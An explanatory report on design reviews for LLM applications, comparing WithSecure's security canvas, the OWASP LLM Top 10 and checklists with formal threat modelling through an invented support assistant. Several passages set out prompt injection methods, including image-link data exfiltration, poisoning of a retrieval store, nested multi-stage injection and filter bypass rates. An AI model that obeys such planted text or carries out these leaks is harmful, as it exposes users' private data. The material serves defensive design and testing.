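# Security canvases and checklists for LLM application design reviews, compared with formal threat modelling

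## What a design review examines and the documents it uses

In a design review, a team examines the planned structure of a software system for security flaws, before or while building it. Teams start early mostly because later changes take more work. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) compares the practice to measuring twice before cutting. Once other programs depend on an interface or a file format, changing it forces changes elsewhere, and a team that finds a problem late has fewer ways to deal with it.

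Many teams now build products on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They often run the design review with a short ready-made document, which may be a one-page diagram of recommended controls (a canvas), a ranked list of risks, or a checklist. In threat modelling, which is slower, the team describes its own system and works out what could go wrong in it. Formal methods for this include STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, and attack trees, which branch from an attacker's goal into the steps that reach it. In *ThreMoLIA*, a proposal for automating threat modelling, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) describe the process as time-consuming and dependent on a security practitioner, and they add that current tools do not cover threats specific to LLMs.

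### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application is a software product that has a language model as one of its components. This report applies every review method to the same invented example, a customer-support assistant. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches a store of past cases for similar ones, looks up customer records and writes a reply. Staff see the drafts on an internal web page, and most drafts need approval before the assistant sends them.

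The developer starts with system instructions (the "system prompt"), which tell the model in ordinary language what the application is for. In the assistant, they set the tone of replies and list what the model may do. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) likens the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it.

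User input comes next. In a chatbot, this is whatever the user types. In the support assistant, it is less obvious who the user is, because staff operate the application but customers, who never see it, write most of its input.

Retrieved text is material the application looks up when a request arrives and adds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a company change the information the application uses without retraining the model. The assistant retrieves passages from past cases.

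Tools are functions outside the model, such as the record lookup and the function that sends email. The model cannot run them itself. It outputs a function's name and parameters, and the application runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. An application that repeats this loop towards a goal is an agent.

Finally, the review examines the output display, which for the assistant is the web page with the drafts. A browser turns formatting codes into links and images, and it fetches the images.

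*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) places the model between the page that users see and the databases, file processors and tools behind it. According to this analysis, the model opens a new path for an attacker's text to reach older components, but does not usually add a new low-level vulnerability of its own. If the model writes database queries, for example, a manipulated model can do the same damage as SQL injection, a long-known attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command.

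### Why instructions and data share one stream

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the software around the model joins the system message, the user's request and any tool results end to end, following a template specific to that model. Special markers show where each piece begins and which role it has. Only these markers separate the pieces, because the model processes all of them with the same internal machinery.

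In the support assistant, the model receives the company's instructions, a stranger's email and three old cases as one text, and continues it. If the continuation calls the lookup tool, the application adds a customer record to the text and the model continues again.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for keeping the two apart. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user prompt did not achieve the separation, and neither better prompts nor further training produced models that were both reliable at it and still useful. Those nine models are now old. *ASIDE* (2025) offers a possible remedy that changes the model's architecture. It rotates the numerical vectors that represent data, so that the same word has a different internal form as data than as an instruction. Models with this change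 scored better on separation even without special safety training, but better scores do not guarantee separation, and a team that rents a commercial model cannot change its architecture.

This shared stream makes prompt injection possible, where text makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates two forms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, according to what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's main user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker lacks that access and plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a typical case in which a job applicant hides a line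 in a CV that makes the recruiter's screening model approve the candidate. In the indirect form, the person harmed is often the application's legitimate user.

A jailbreak is narrower than prompt injection. NIST defines it as a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output, for instance to make the model produce harmful material it would normally refuse. The two overlap because an attacker can use a jailbreak to override a system prompt. Indirect injection is the main worry for the support assistant, since customers reach the model only through their emails.

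NIST compares the missing separation between instructions and data in language models to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C calls that comparison dangerous, because programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever treating input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks they may never have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Their practical advice differs less, since NIST also advises developers to design systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output when attackers can reach it. On either view, a reviewer should ask what a misled model could do in the design under review, because no filter will reliably stop the model from being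 misled.

### Five flaws in the support assistant

The support assistant has five flaws, all in the design around the model. Replacing the model with a better one would not fix the first four.

1. The draft page loads images from any address. In Practical AI's *Threat modeling LLM apps*, a podcast interview, the security consultant Donato Capitella explains how this leaks data. An injected instruction makes the model write an image reference whose web address contains private information. The browser tries to fetch the image, and the request itself delivers the information to whoever runs that address. No member of staff has to click on anything.

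2. The lookup tool can read every customer's record. It takes a customer number as a parameter, and the model supplies the number. The consultancy that employs Capitella found nearly the same fault in a real product, as WithSecure's *Generative AI Security* recounts: a start-up's support agent could change address details, and its interface let the model choose the user ID. The consultants advised the client to remove that parameter and let the login session supply the identity. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the mechanism is simple enough to check by reasoning. David C passes on a rule that fits the case: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An email from one customer would then open one customer's record.

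3. Closed cases return to the store unchecked. When staff close a case, the whole exchange, including the customer's own words, joins the past cases that the assistant searches. Any customer can therefore write text that the model will read months later while it answers someone else. Control over such a source is the capability that an attacker needs for indirect injection.

4. No log links an action to the text that prompted it. The company can see that the assistant sent a reply or opened a record at a certain time. It cannot see which email or which old case was in the model's input at that moment. WithSecure lists weak logging among the common pitfalls of such systems, and David C suggests that developers consider recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. He points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack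 at an early stage.

5. Replies that state company policy go out unreviewed. The team regarded them as routine and exempted them from approval. Models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false, known as hallucinations, so a customer may receive a wrong answer about, say, a refund deadline, with no attacker involved. In the Practical AI interview Capitella gives hallucination and attacker control as two separate reasons for distrusting a model's output.

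The third and fifth flaws make each other worse. When a closed case containing a wrong policy reply enters the store, the assistant may later retrieve that reply as a precedent.

### Four kinds of document

A canvas sets out controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect a harmful event. WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas* fits on one page, with the model in the middle and groups of recommended controls around its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Capitella, who helped to develop it, says the canvas focuses on controls because clients had a product to ship and wanted to know which ones to put around it. The best-known guidance, he says, gave them a list of risks, some of which nobody knows how to fix.

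That list of risks is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. It ranks categories of risk by judged importance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP published the third version on August 4, 2026, with prompt injection first again. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency follow, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency is the risk from giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and the assistant's lookup tool is an example.

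A checklist is a set of items or questions that the reviewer answers one by one. Some checklists are general, and others come from a closer analysis. WithSecure describes assessing risks for a large company, running threat modelling exercises, and then turning the findings into a checklist for future projects. Teams that use such a list benefit from the earlier analysis with little effort, but the list may not cover parts of a new project that the earlier systems did not have.

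A threat model is specific to one system, and someone has to analyse that system to produce it. Jedrzejewski et al. define it as a list of the threats identified in a given application, with the mitigation for each. The other three documents exist before the team meets, and most of them are the same for every team.

The term covers both the activity and the written result. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Much of the value may lie in the conversation. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, Shostack recalls that Microsoft's process had 17 steps when he arrived. The first was to list all assumptions, and nobody used the list afterwards. He cut the process to five steps and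 later to four. A threat model can therefore become mere paperwork, and its length is weak evidence of its quality.

### Shostack's four questions

Shostack reduced threat modelling further, to four questions, and he insists on their exact wording. The first is "What are we working on?" A team can answer it with a whiteboard sketch or a data-flow diagram, which shows a system as processes, data stores and the flows between them. He avoids "What are we building?" because it encourages the team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change.

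The question "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat" so that people without security training can contribute and nobody argues about terminology. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team may fix the problem, remove a feature, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed and whether the team had found any threats. It now also covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. The wording in the Threat Modeling Manifesto is "good enough" instead of "good". Shostack, who co-wrote the manifesto, accepts that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

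OWASP observes that most threat modelling techniques answer one or more of these questions, so the questions are useful for comparing documents that otherwise have little in common. The table shows how fully a team could answer them using each document alone.

| Document | The system | What can go wrong | The response | Check on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas | A generic drawing only | Implied by the controls | General controls | Not covered |
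| Ranked risk list | Not covered | General categories | Help with priorities | Not covered |
| Checklist | Not covered | Implied by the items | Listed measures | Whether each item is in place |
| Threat model | A description of this system | Threats to this system | A decision on each threat | Covered, if the team returns to it |

The first column of answers matters most for the support assistant. Its case store refills itself from customers' emails, which is specific to this product, and a team learns it by asking what it is working on. A generic drawing can show a data store and recommend checks on its output, but somebody still has to notice how the text got in. This is the sort of issue the Manifesto refers to in valuing finding and fixing design issues over "checkbox compliance". The short documents help more with the second question. A team that has never heard of indirect prompt injection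 will probably not think of it unprompted, however carefully it draws its own system, and a ranked list introduces the idea in a minute.

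## The LLM application security canvas, control by control

WithSecure's canvas is a good example because several versions survive and its main designer, Donato Capitella, has publicly explained his choices. Version 2.3 is a single slide that shows untrusted input entering the model on one side, output leaving on the other, and tool calls branching off. The subtitle gives the purpose as protection against jailbreaks and prompt injection. WithSecure also offered the slide on its webinar page, *Building secure LLM apps into your business*, as the "prompt injection defense canvas". That name fits better than the printed title, which implies security for the whole application.

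### Why a map of controls, and why it starts from the output

Capitella came to the canvas from penetration testing, which means attacking a client's system with permission to find its flaws. His team looked at what clients and open-source projects were building and worked out what an attacker could gain from each. In the Practical AI interview, he rejects the question of which language model is most secure, comparing it to asking whether a knife is safe, since a knife that cuts well can always hurt someone. He would rather ask which documents the model can read, who can talk to it and whether it has tools.

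This explains his preference for controls over a list of risks. A developer can block images from unapproved addresses in an afternoon, but can't finish a task like "remove prompt injection".

He tells clients to work backwards from the output, because that is where the model's text begins to have effects. The application either shows the text to someone or extracts an action from it and carries that action out. His example is the image leak, the first flaw in the support assistant. The leak needs private data and an attacker's text in the model's input, and a display that fetches images automatically. The team can't remove the customer data, because the assistant needs it to write replies. It can try to filter out the attacker's text, but that may not work. It can certainly stop the page from fetching images from unknown addresses, which closes this route whatever the model outputs.

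The example also shows a weakness in human approval. The browser fetches the image when a staff member opens the draft to review it, so the data leaves before anyone can reject the reply.

### Checks on the input

The slide's first input control is use-case-specific validation of length, format, language and character set. These checks take little compute and mostly need no machine learning. Capitella points out that an application that accepts 50,000 tokens will be expensive even if nobody attacks it. He advises checking the language because many jailbreaks use languages in which models have had little safety training. For a product that reads email, he would also check the sender's domain and its reputation, as mail systems have long done. He thinks the most common mistake in this field is to assume that every security problem around a language model needs another model to solve it.

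Next come filters that block common jailbreak and injection patterns. The slide lists several ways to build them:

- matching exact text or regular expressions (patterns of characters);
- comparing the input's meaning with known attacks by means of embeddings, which are numerical representations of text;
- training a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories;
- asking a second language model to act as judge.

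Capitella warns against relying on the judge, which reads the attacker's text and can fall for an injection too.

Two other controls address misuse more than data theft. Moderation catches hate speech, violence and similar content, while topical guardrails reject requests outside the product's purpose, such as political questions to a financial assistant. Both suit a chatbot better than the support assistant. If a filter drops an angry customer's abusive email, staff may miss a complaint they need to read.

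### Separating instructions from data

For the prompt, the canvas recommends "spotlighting", a group of techniques that help the model distinguish its instructions from the material it should process. Border strings mark where untrusted text begins and ends. Data-marking inserts a special character throughout the text so every part of it looks different from an instruction. In the multi-turn version, the developer puts the data and the instructions in separate conversation turns.

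In the support assistant, these techniques would wrap both the customer's email and the old cases, since customers wrote parts of those too. They address the cause of prompt injection most directly, but they only make the model less likely to follow planted text. In the tests of nine models described earlier, prompting of this sort did not produce reliable separation. The slide says the techniques "help" the model, and a reviewer should not read that as a claim that they prevent injection.

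### Checks on the output

The output list is the longest on the slide. Its first controls are to allow only expected types of content and to strictly validate values in structured formats such as JSON. If the model must choose a case category from twelve options, the application can reject anything else, and an injected instruction can at worst cause a wrong category.

The control for the image leak is to block links, scripts and images unless their addresses are on an allow-list. Safe rendering is a second protection, applied in the browser. Output encoding makes the browser display code as plain text, and the website sends a Content Security Policy that limits where the browser may load content from.

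Free text is harder to filter because, as Capitella concedes, a reply may contain a sentence in brackets telling the reader to send money somewhere, with no link or code to catch. The canvas's controls here are moderation for harmful content and checks for invented facts and off-topic replies, all of which depend on judging what the text means. For some products, he suggests a stricter design drawn from call-centre software he once worked on, in which human agents followed predefined workflows and could say only what the workflow allowed. Similarly, the support assistant's model could pick the relevant paragraph of company policy, and the application would insert the approved wording.

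### Tools, approval and rate limits

The canvas lists least privilege, downstream checks and sandboxing beside the tool calls. Least privilege means giving the model only the access its task needs. With a downstream check, a system such as the customer database verifies that a request is allowed to open a record, regardless of what the model asked for. Sandboxing runs a tool in an isolated environment to contain any damage.

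The slide also recommends limiting what the function behind each tool can do and making sure it has no ordinary vulnerabilities, with a reference to the "OWASP Top 10", presumably the older list for web applications. Even a few tools can give an agent wide reach. Capitella tested browser agents that could only click and type, and a malicious web page could still direct such an agent to the user's mailbox to fetch a login code.

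The canvas then requires human approval for all sensitive actions. This covers cases that filters can't handle, but the team has to decide which actions are sensitive. Rate limits restrict how much anyone can send, which slows down attackers who need many attempts and limits the bill, since model providers charge by the token. Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* describes attacks that make a model write very long outputs just to use up its quota or cost the owner money.

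### The four rules and the earlier versions

Four rules in large type sum up the slide. Rule 1 is to treat the model as untrusted, Rule 2 to validate its outputs, Rule 3 to validate its inputs, and Rule 4 to adapt content moderation and suspend offenders. Outputs come before inputs, which is the only sign on the slide of Capitella's advice to work backwards.

The last rule exists because filters are probabilistic. Capitella guesses in the interview that detection stops "80% of the attacks, maybe", and says that a team without monitoring and automatic responses is "really doing nothing". He would have the application count how often each user triggers a check. If one user triggers four alerts in a minute, either the checks are blocking legitimate requests, which someone should investigate, or the user is tampering and the application should suspend the account.

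Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing the filter. An attacker with ten attempts then has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the application suspends the account at the third detection, that chance falls to 49%, which is a large improvement but still too high for a system whose safety depends on the filter. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures.

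Rule 4 also fits the support assistant poorly. Customers have no account with the assistant, and a suspended sender can write again from a new address. With indirect injection, the session that triggers the alert may belong to the victim, here the staff member who opened the case. The application would have to trace the alert to the email that caused it, but it lacks the log needed to do so (the fourth flaw).

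Version 2.0 of WithSecure's canvas had only Rule 1 and lacked rate limits and sandboxing. *Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?* (Capitella, 2024), a set of conference slides from November 2024, shows version 2.1, which added both controls and Rules 2 and 3. Version 2.3 added Rule 4, strict validation of field values, and the checks for invented facts and off-topic replies. It also replaced a general item on detecting attacks with a narrower one on blocking "common" patterns. Capitella had already recommended suspension in the podcast interview, which its publisher, Changelog, dates to August 2024.

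Version 2.3 of the canvas is undated. WithSecure's consulting unit relaunched as a company called Reversec on April 28, 2025, according to Reversec's press release *New company unites decades of experience to deliver consulting services* (2025). Capitella now works at Reversec. No later version of the canvas seems to be public under either company's name.

### The canvas applied to the support assistant

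A team that reviewed the assistant with version 2.3 alone would get the following results.

| Flaw | Nearest control on the canvas | Does the canvas bring it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft page loads images from any address | Block images and links that are not on an allow-list | Yes, by name |
| Lookup tool reads every customer's record | Least privilege, limited scope, downstream checks | Yes, in general terms |
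| Closed cases return to the store unchecked | The label "untrusted input sources" | Only if the team already distrusts its own store |
| No log links an action to the text behind it | None | No |
| Policy replies go out unreviewed | Checks for invented facts, approval of sensitive actions | Yes, though the team may keep its exemption |

The canvas therefore brings up three flaws, points indirectly to one and misses one. It works best on the image flaw, because a team can connect the printed words with its own draft page without a security background.

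A team might tick "least privilege" for the lookup tool because it can only read records. Nothing on the slide would help them find the actual fault, which is that the model supplies the customer number.

The drawing is the problem for the case store, because it has no line from the output back to the input. Past cases look like the company's own records, so a team could easily leave them out when listing untrusted sources. Input filters would give some protection by scanning each email on arrival, but any injection they miss stays in the store, and the assistant may retrieve it many times.

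The result for policy replies depends on the version. Version 2.0 has no check for invented facts and requires approval only for sensitive actions. The team had classed these replies as routine, so an old copy of the slide would probably not have changed the team's mind.

### How far the canvas relies on input filters

Published test results for input filters can look reassuring. *Spikee* (2025), the documentation for a testing tool whose lead developer is Capitella, reports how several products handled 238 malicious prompts and 30 harmless documents. InjecGuard, a detection model, caught every attack and wrongly flagged one harmless document. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields missed 21 attacks and flagged four harmless documents. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, at its high setting, missed 29 and flagged one.

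These figures support only a weak conclusion. The attacks were a fixed set from December 2024, whereas a real attacker who fails rewrites the prompt and tries again. The results also predate the tool's feature for dynamic attacks, which vary as they go. Thirty harmless documents are too few to distinguish a product that flags 3% of them from one that flags 13%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a support desk receiving a thousand emails a day.

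Professional testers of these systems don't trust filters to stop a determined attacker. Capitella (2026) writes in the talk abstract *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* that prompt-based guardrails tend to fail against such attackers, and that teams must combine them with controls in the application. NCC Group, another security consultancy, is harsher, describing companies that try unsuccessfully to patch the model with guardrails when they should design applications so that prompt injection becomes irrelevant. Its *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* attributes severe vulnerabilities to confusing content filtering with secure design. Capitella's firm and NCC Group both sell this kind of testing, but they also have direct experience of which attacks get past the guardrails.

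A reader can test whether the canvas depends on filters by crossing out every item that works only if a model judges text correctly. That removes classifier-based pattern detection, moderation, topical guardrails, spotlighting, the checks for invented facts, and most of Rule 4. The remaining controls are length limits, strict field values, the allow-list for links, safe rendering, least privilege, downstream checks, sandboxing, human approval and rate limits. They are enough to fix the image leak and the lookup tool, but they do little about a wrong or offensive reply beyond having a person read it first.

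The canvas is therefore sound even without its filters where the danger is stolen data or an unauthorised action. But every item has the same tick mark, so "block common patterns" looks as dependable as "least privilege", and a hurried team may buy a filter and think it has covered half the canvas.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) takes the structural approach further by proposing that once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The support assistant would follow this principle if the application fixed the customer number before the model saw the email.

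### What the canvas leaves out

The slide doesn't cover what is worth stealing, who might want it or who would suffer, so a team using the canvas has to add those questions itself. In the interview, Capitella says to build a threat model by asking what data the team feeds to the model, since an attacker can extract only that, and then who the attacker is, what that person controls and who the victim is. For the assistant, the answers would show that any customer could attack any other customer.

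The canvas also has no box for stored data. Capitella says that if he were attacking a company that ran its own model, he would ignore the model and look for the database of users' conversations. The assistant's case store is such a database.

It also doesn't cover the model's origins. Palo Alto Networks' infographic *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* maps the 2025 OWASP risks onto the parts of an application, with separate places for training data and for the retrieval store with its embeddings. Most teams that rent a model can't inspect its training data, but they can ask who supplies the model, what the supplier keeps from customers' emails, and what happens when the supplier changes the model version.

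Logging is a more surprising gap, given that Capitella considers monitoring indispensable. In the interview he explains that a company's security staff will see nothing related to the model unless the application sends them alerts, because only the application has the context. Rule 4 implies a record of each user's filter alerts, but that record would not show which old case had prompted a particular reply.

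The canvas has a single box in the middle, but many products now pass a request through several model calls in a row. Capitella built a sample application that writes exercise plans this way. One call rewrites the user's request, another decides which part of the application should handle it, a third produces the plan as structured data, and a fourth turns the plan into readable text. By design, the third call outputs only numbers that refer to exercises in a database, so an attacker's text should not be able to pass through it.

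Ordinary test attacks appeared to fail against the application. The first model followed the injected text, but its output then had the wrong format for the next stage, and the application stopped with an error. A tester would have marked it as safe although the first stage was already compromised. Capitella then wrote a single input containing nested instructions, one for each stage. These made the third call add a free-text field to its structured output. The last call treated that field as an instruction, which let Capitella control the text shown to the user and leak the user's profile through an image.

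A strict check between the third and fourth calls would have rejected the extra field. Version 2.3 comes close to recommending this, but its wording concerns field values. In the article on chained calls, Capitella restates Rule 2 and adds that the output should contain no additional fields. A team with only the slide could validate every expected number and still let the extra field through.

The assistant would face the same problem if the team added a step that summarised each email before drafting a reply. The summary would look like internal data, even though a stranger's text had shaped it. Rule 1 covers this in principle, since a summary by an untrusted model is untrusted too, but a drawing with one model in it doesn't show that. Capitella accepts this point in a 2026 abstract, which says that guardrails can't sit on one isolated prompt and that teams should design them around how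 the application moves data and enforces permissions. To do that, teams need a drawing of their particular system.

### Another one-page canvas, and the question of testing

Open Security Architecture, which publishes reusable security designs, has a comparable diagram for the use of language models. It includes input cleaning, injection detection and output verification, and tags each control with codes from a standard catalogue. A large company can match those codes to controls that its auditors already check, which it can't do with the WithSecure slide. The diagram also recommends testing with hostile prompts every quarter, and treats the system prompt as policy, not as a secret. It overstates one control, "structural separation enforced at runtime" between instructions and user input, because markers in a prompt cannot guarantee that separation.

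Nobody appears to have published a test of either canvas. The WithSecure version is based on its designers' experience with clients, and the *Spikee* figures measure products that a team might use for one of the canvas's items. Neither shows whether a team finds more flaws with the canvas than without it, or how often a team ticks a control that its design lacks.

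## Ranked lists of risks and how they are compiled

The canvas gives a team controls and leaves it to work out which risks they address, whereas the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications starts from the risks. Each of its ten categories covers how the problem arises, example attacks and suggested mitigations. OWASP's documents are free and have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells testing for LLM applications, says that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, so a small team may first see the list in a customer's procurement questionnaire.

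OWASP released the first edition of its LLM Top 10 in 2023 and the second, which it calls the 2025 edition, in November 2024. OWASP's download page (2026) dates the third edition August 3, 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing firm Citadelo, the document grew from 46 pages to 122, so a team that reads only the ten headings skips nearly all of it.

### The ten categories

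OWASP's diagram is easier to follow than the numbered order. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, describes it as a target with three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into an application, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the resulting harm.

Prompt Injection is in the outer ring. The 2026 entry extends it to instructions hidden in images and audio, and to injected text that the application saves in long-term memory or a document store, where it affects later sessions. DCOD describes a case in which invisible characters in shared documents made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a two-factor login code for Slack.

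Supply Chain, also in the outer ring, covers components that the team did not make, such as the model, software packages, datasets and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). DCOD's example is an unofficial email package, postmark-mcp, that secretly sent copies of emails from about 300 organisations to an outside address. A model's documentation may describe where the model came from, but only signatures and file hashes can show that nobody has swapped the file.

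In Data and Model Poisoning, someone corrupts the data that trains a model or that the application feeds to it. Older editions of the list concentrated on training data, but the category now also includes documents that an application retrieves. Poisoning is hard to notice because the system usually keeps working. A backdoor may do nothing until a particular phrase appears, so routine tests pass.

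Excessive Agency, the best-known category in the middle ring, can come from unnecessary functions, permissions or autonomy. Citadelo illustrates all three with a tool that summarises emails. The tool needs only to read the mailbox of the person who asked. It has an unnecessary function if it can also send mail, unnecessary permissions if it can send as any user, and unnecessary autonomy if it sends without asking anyone.

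Hidden Context Exposure occurs when an outsider extracts or reconstructs text that the application gives the model but does not show to users, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders will discover all of it, so passwords don't belong there and an instruction like "only managers may see this" does not control access.

The Vector and Embedding Weaknesses category covers the search step in retrieval. When several customers share a store, a search for one customer may return another's documents. An attacker who obtains the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the original text. Respan points out that many of these attacks work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, which separates the category from prompt injection.

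Improper Output Handling means that the application passes the model's output to a browser, database or command line without checking it. OWASP puts false output in a separate category. An accurate reply can still contain code that a browser should not run.

The middle of the list covers three kinds of harm. Sensitive Information Disclosure means that confidential data reaches someone with no right to it, and the 2026 entry includes routes other than the model's reply, such as tool parameters, logs and response times. Unbounded Consumption means that the application sets no effective limit on use of the model, so an attacker can take the service down, run up the owner's bill or copy the model by querying it on a large scale. Commenting on the list, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the software security company ReversingLabs that one user request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds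 of operations. Misinformation is false or misleading output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on.

The rings are approximate. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), posted on the Taiwanese site iThome, reads the official document closely and notes that OWASP draws dashed borders around the four middle categories because each can belong to more than one ring. For example, excessive agency becomes a way in when an attacker has already compromised a tool.

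### What moved since the 2025 edition

The last column of this table restates each category as a question for a design review. The wording is not OWASP's.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Question for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Which text written by outsiders can reach the model, now or later? |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | By what routes, besides the reply, could data in the model's input get out? |
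| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | If an attacker chose the model's output, what is the worst its tools would do? |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Who made each model, package and dataset, and how would we notice a substitution? |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Who can add to the data that the application learns from or searches? |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | How much can one request, or one sender, cost us? |
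| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Who or what acts on an answer before anyone checks it? |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | What would an outsider gain from reading everything we send to the model? |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Does each search return only what this requester may see? |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Which program receives the output, and what could the text make it do? |

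Unbounded Consumption climbed the most, by four places. Excessive Agency climbed only three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the application security testing vendor Invicti, calls its climb the biggest.

Improper Output Handling fell five places, but its scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output and insecure code written by coding assistants. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP tool project, warned in the ReversingLabs article against reading the fall as good news. He thinks the category fell only because those above it became more urgent.

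OWASP also added new attacks to existing categories instead of creating categories with little content. It had done the same in 2025, when it merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and split Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

These changes make the category codes in older documents ambiguous. For example, LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition but means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. Respan advises teams to write the edition beside every code. OWASP's website added to the confusion. When Eric checked on August 5, the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site, and the page had not changed a week later. The 2026 edition does make it easier to match the list to other frameworks, because a single appendix maps the ten categories to nine of them, including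 MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

### How OWASP made the ranking

For earlier editions, OWASP relied on judgement alone, asking hundreds of practitioners which risks mattered most. For 2026 it gave their vote three-quarters of the weight and records of actual incidents one-quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders, who gave incidents less weight because "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. Incident records could still move a category when they differed sharply from the vote.

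The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read and sort the records. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, and the remaining 14% or so lacked enough detail. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

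It is unclear how well the classifiers worked. Neither Wilson's account nor the coverage by Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti gives an error rate or mentions people re-reading a sample of the records to check the sorting. This matters because many cases fit several categories. In one case, for example, someone altered the built-in instructions of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. DCOD places it under excessive agency, but another reader could reasonably call it a supply-chain attack.

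The word "incident" also covers both flaws recorded in vulnerability databases and events recorded in harm databases. Researchers often find the flaws, and attackers may never have used them. A count that combines flaws and events measures neither how often attacks succeed nor how much damage they do.

Even with accurate sorting, the published weights do not fully explain the order. If OWASP had averaged the two rankings using those weights, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked near the top on both, would have had a lower average and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined more detailed data than ranks, such as each category's share of the votes, or let expert judgement decide the top position. Citadelo's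 account, in which expert opinion kept prompt injection first, fits either possibility.

### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

That explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with OWASP's other views. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models learn to detect them, and the new edition advises teams to assume that injection will succeed. If defences are that unreliable, they can hardly have pushed the most feared attack out of the top ten. System design good enough to make injections harmless, and so leave them unrecorded, would also prevent damage from excessive agency, yet OWASP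 finds plenty of incidents in that category.

Disclosure of confidential data offers a rough test, because companies have spent decades defending against it, yet incidents are common in the records. The comparison is imperfect because many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data, and no similar rule requires anyone to report that a model was tricked.

At least three other explanations could account for the gap:

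- The classifiers may sort by outcome. Injection is a way in, so a record usually also describes what happened next. The Copilot case could count as injection or as disclosure of a login code. If many records like it went to other categories, injection would look rare while disclosure and excessive agency looked common, which is the pattern OWASP found.
- Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many people use, so that users of an affected version know to update. If an email fools a company's own support assistant, there is no product version to list and no other customer to warn.
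- Victims may not notice or may stay silent. A company without a log like the one missing from the support assistant would see a strange reply and have no means of tracing it to an injected instruction.

New reporting rules may help only a little. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) discusses the rise of excessive agency alongside a European reporting duty that took effect on September 11, 2026, but says the duty is aimed at something else.

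Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question. OWASP could make progress by sorting the same 6,639 records twice, by how the attack began and by the harm it caused, since its diagram already separates the two. If many disclosure and agency incidents began with injected text, the way incidents were sorted would explain most of the shortage, but if few did, the defence effect would look like a stronger explanation.

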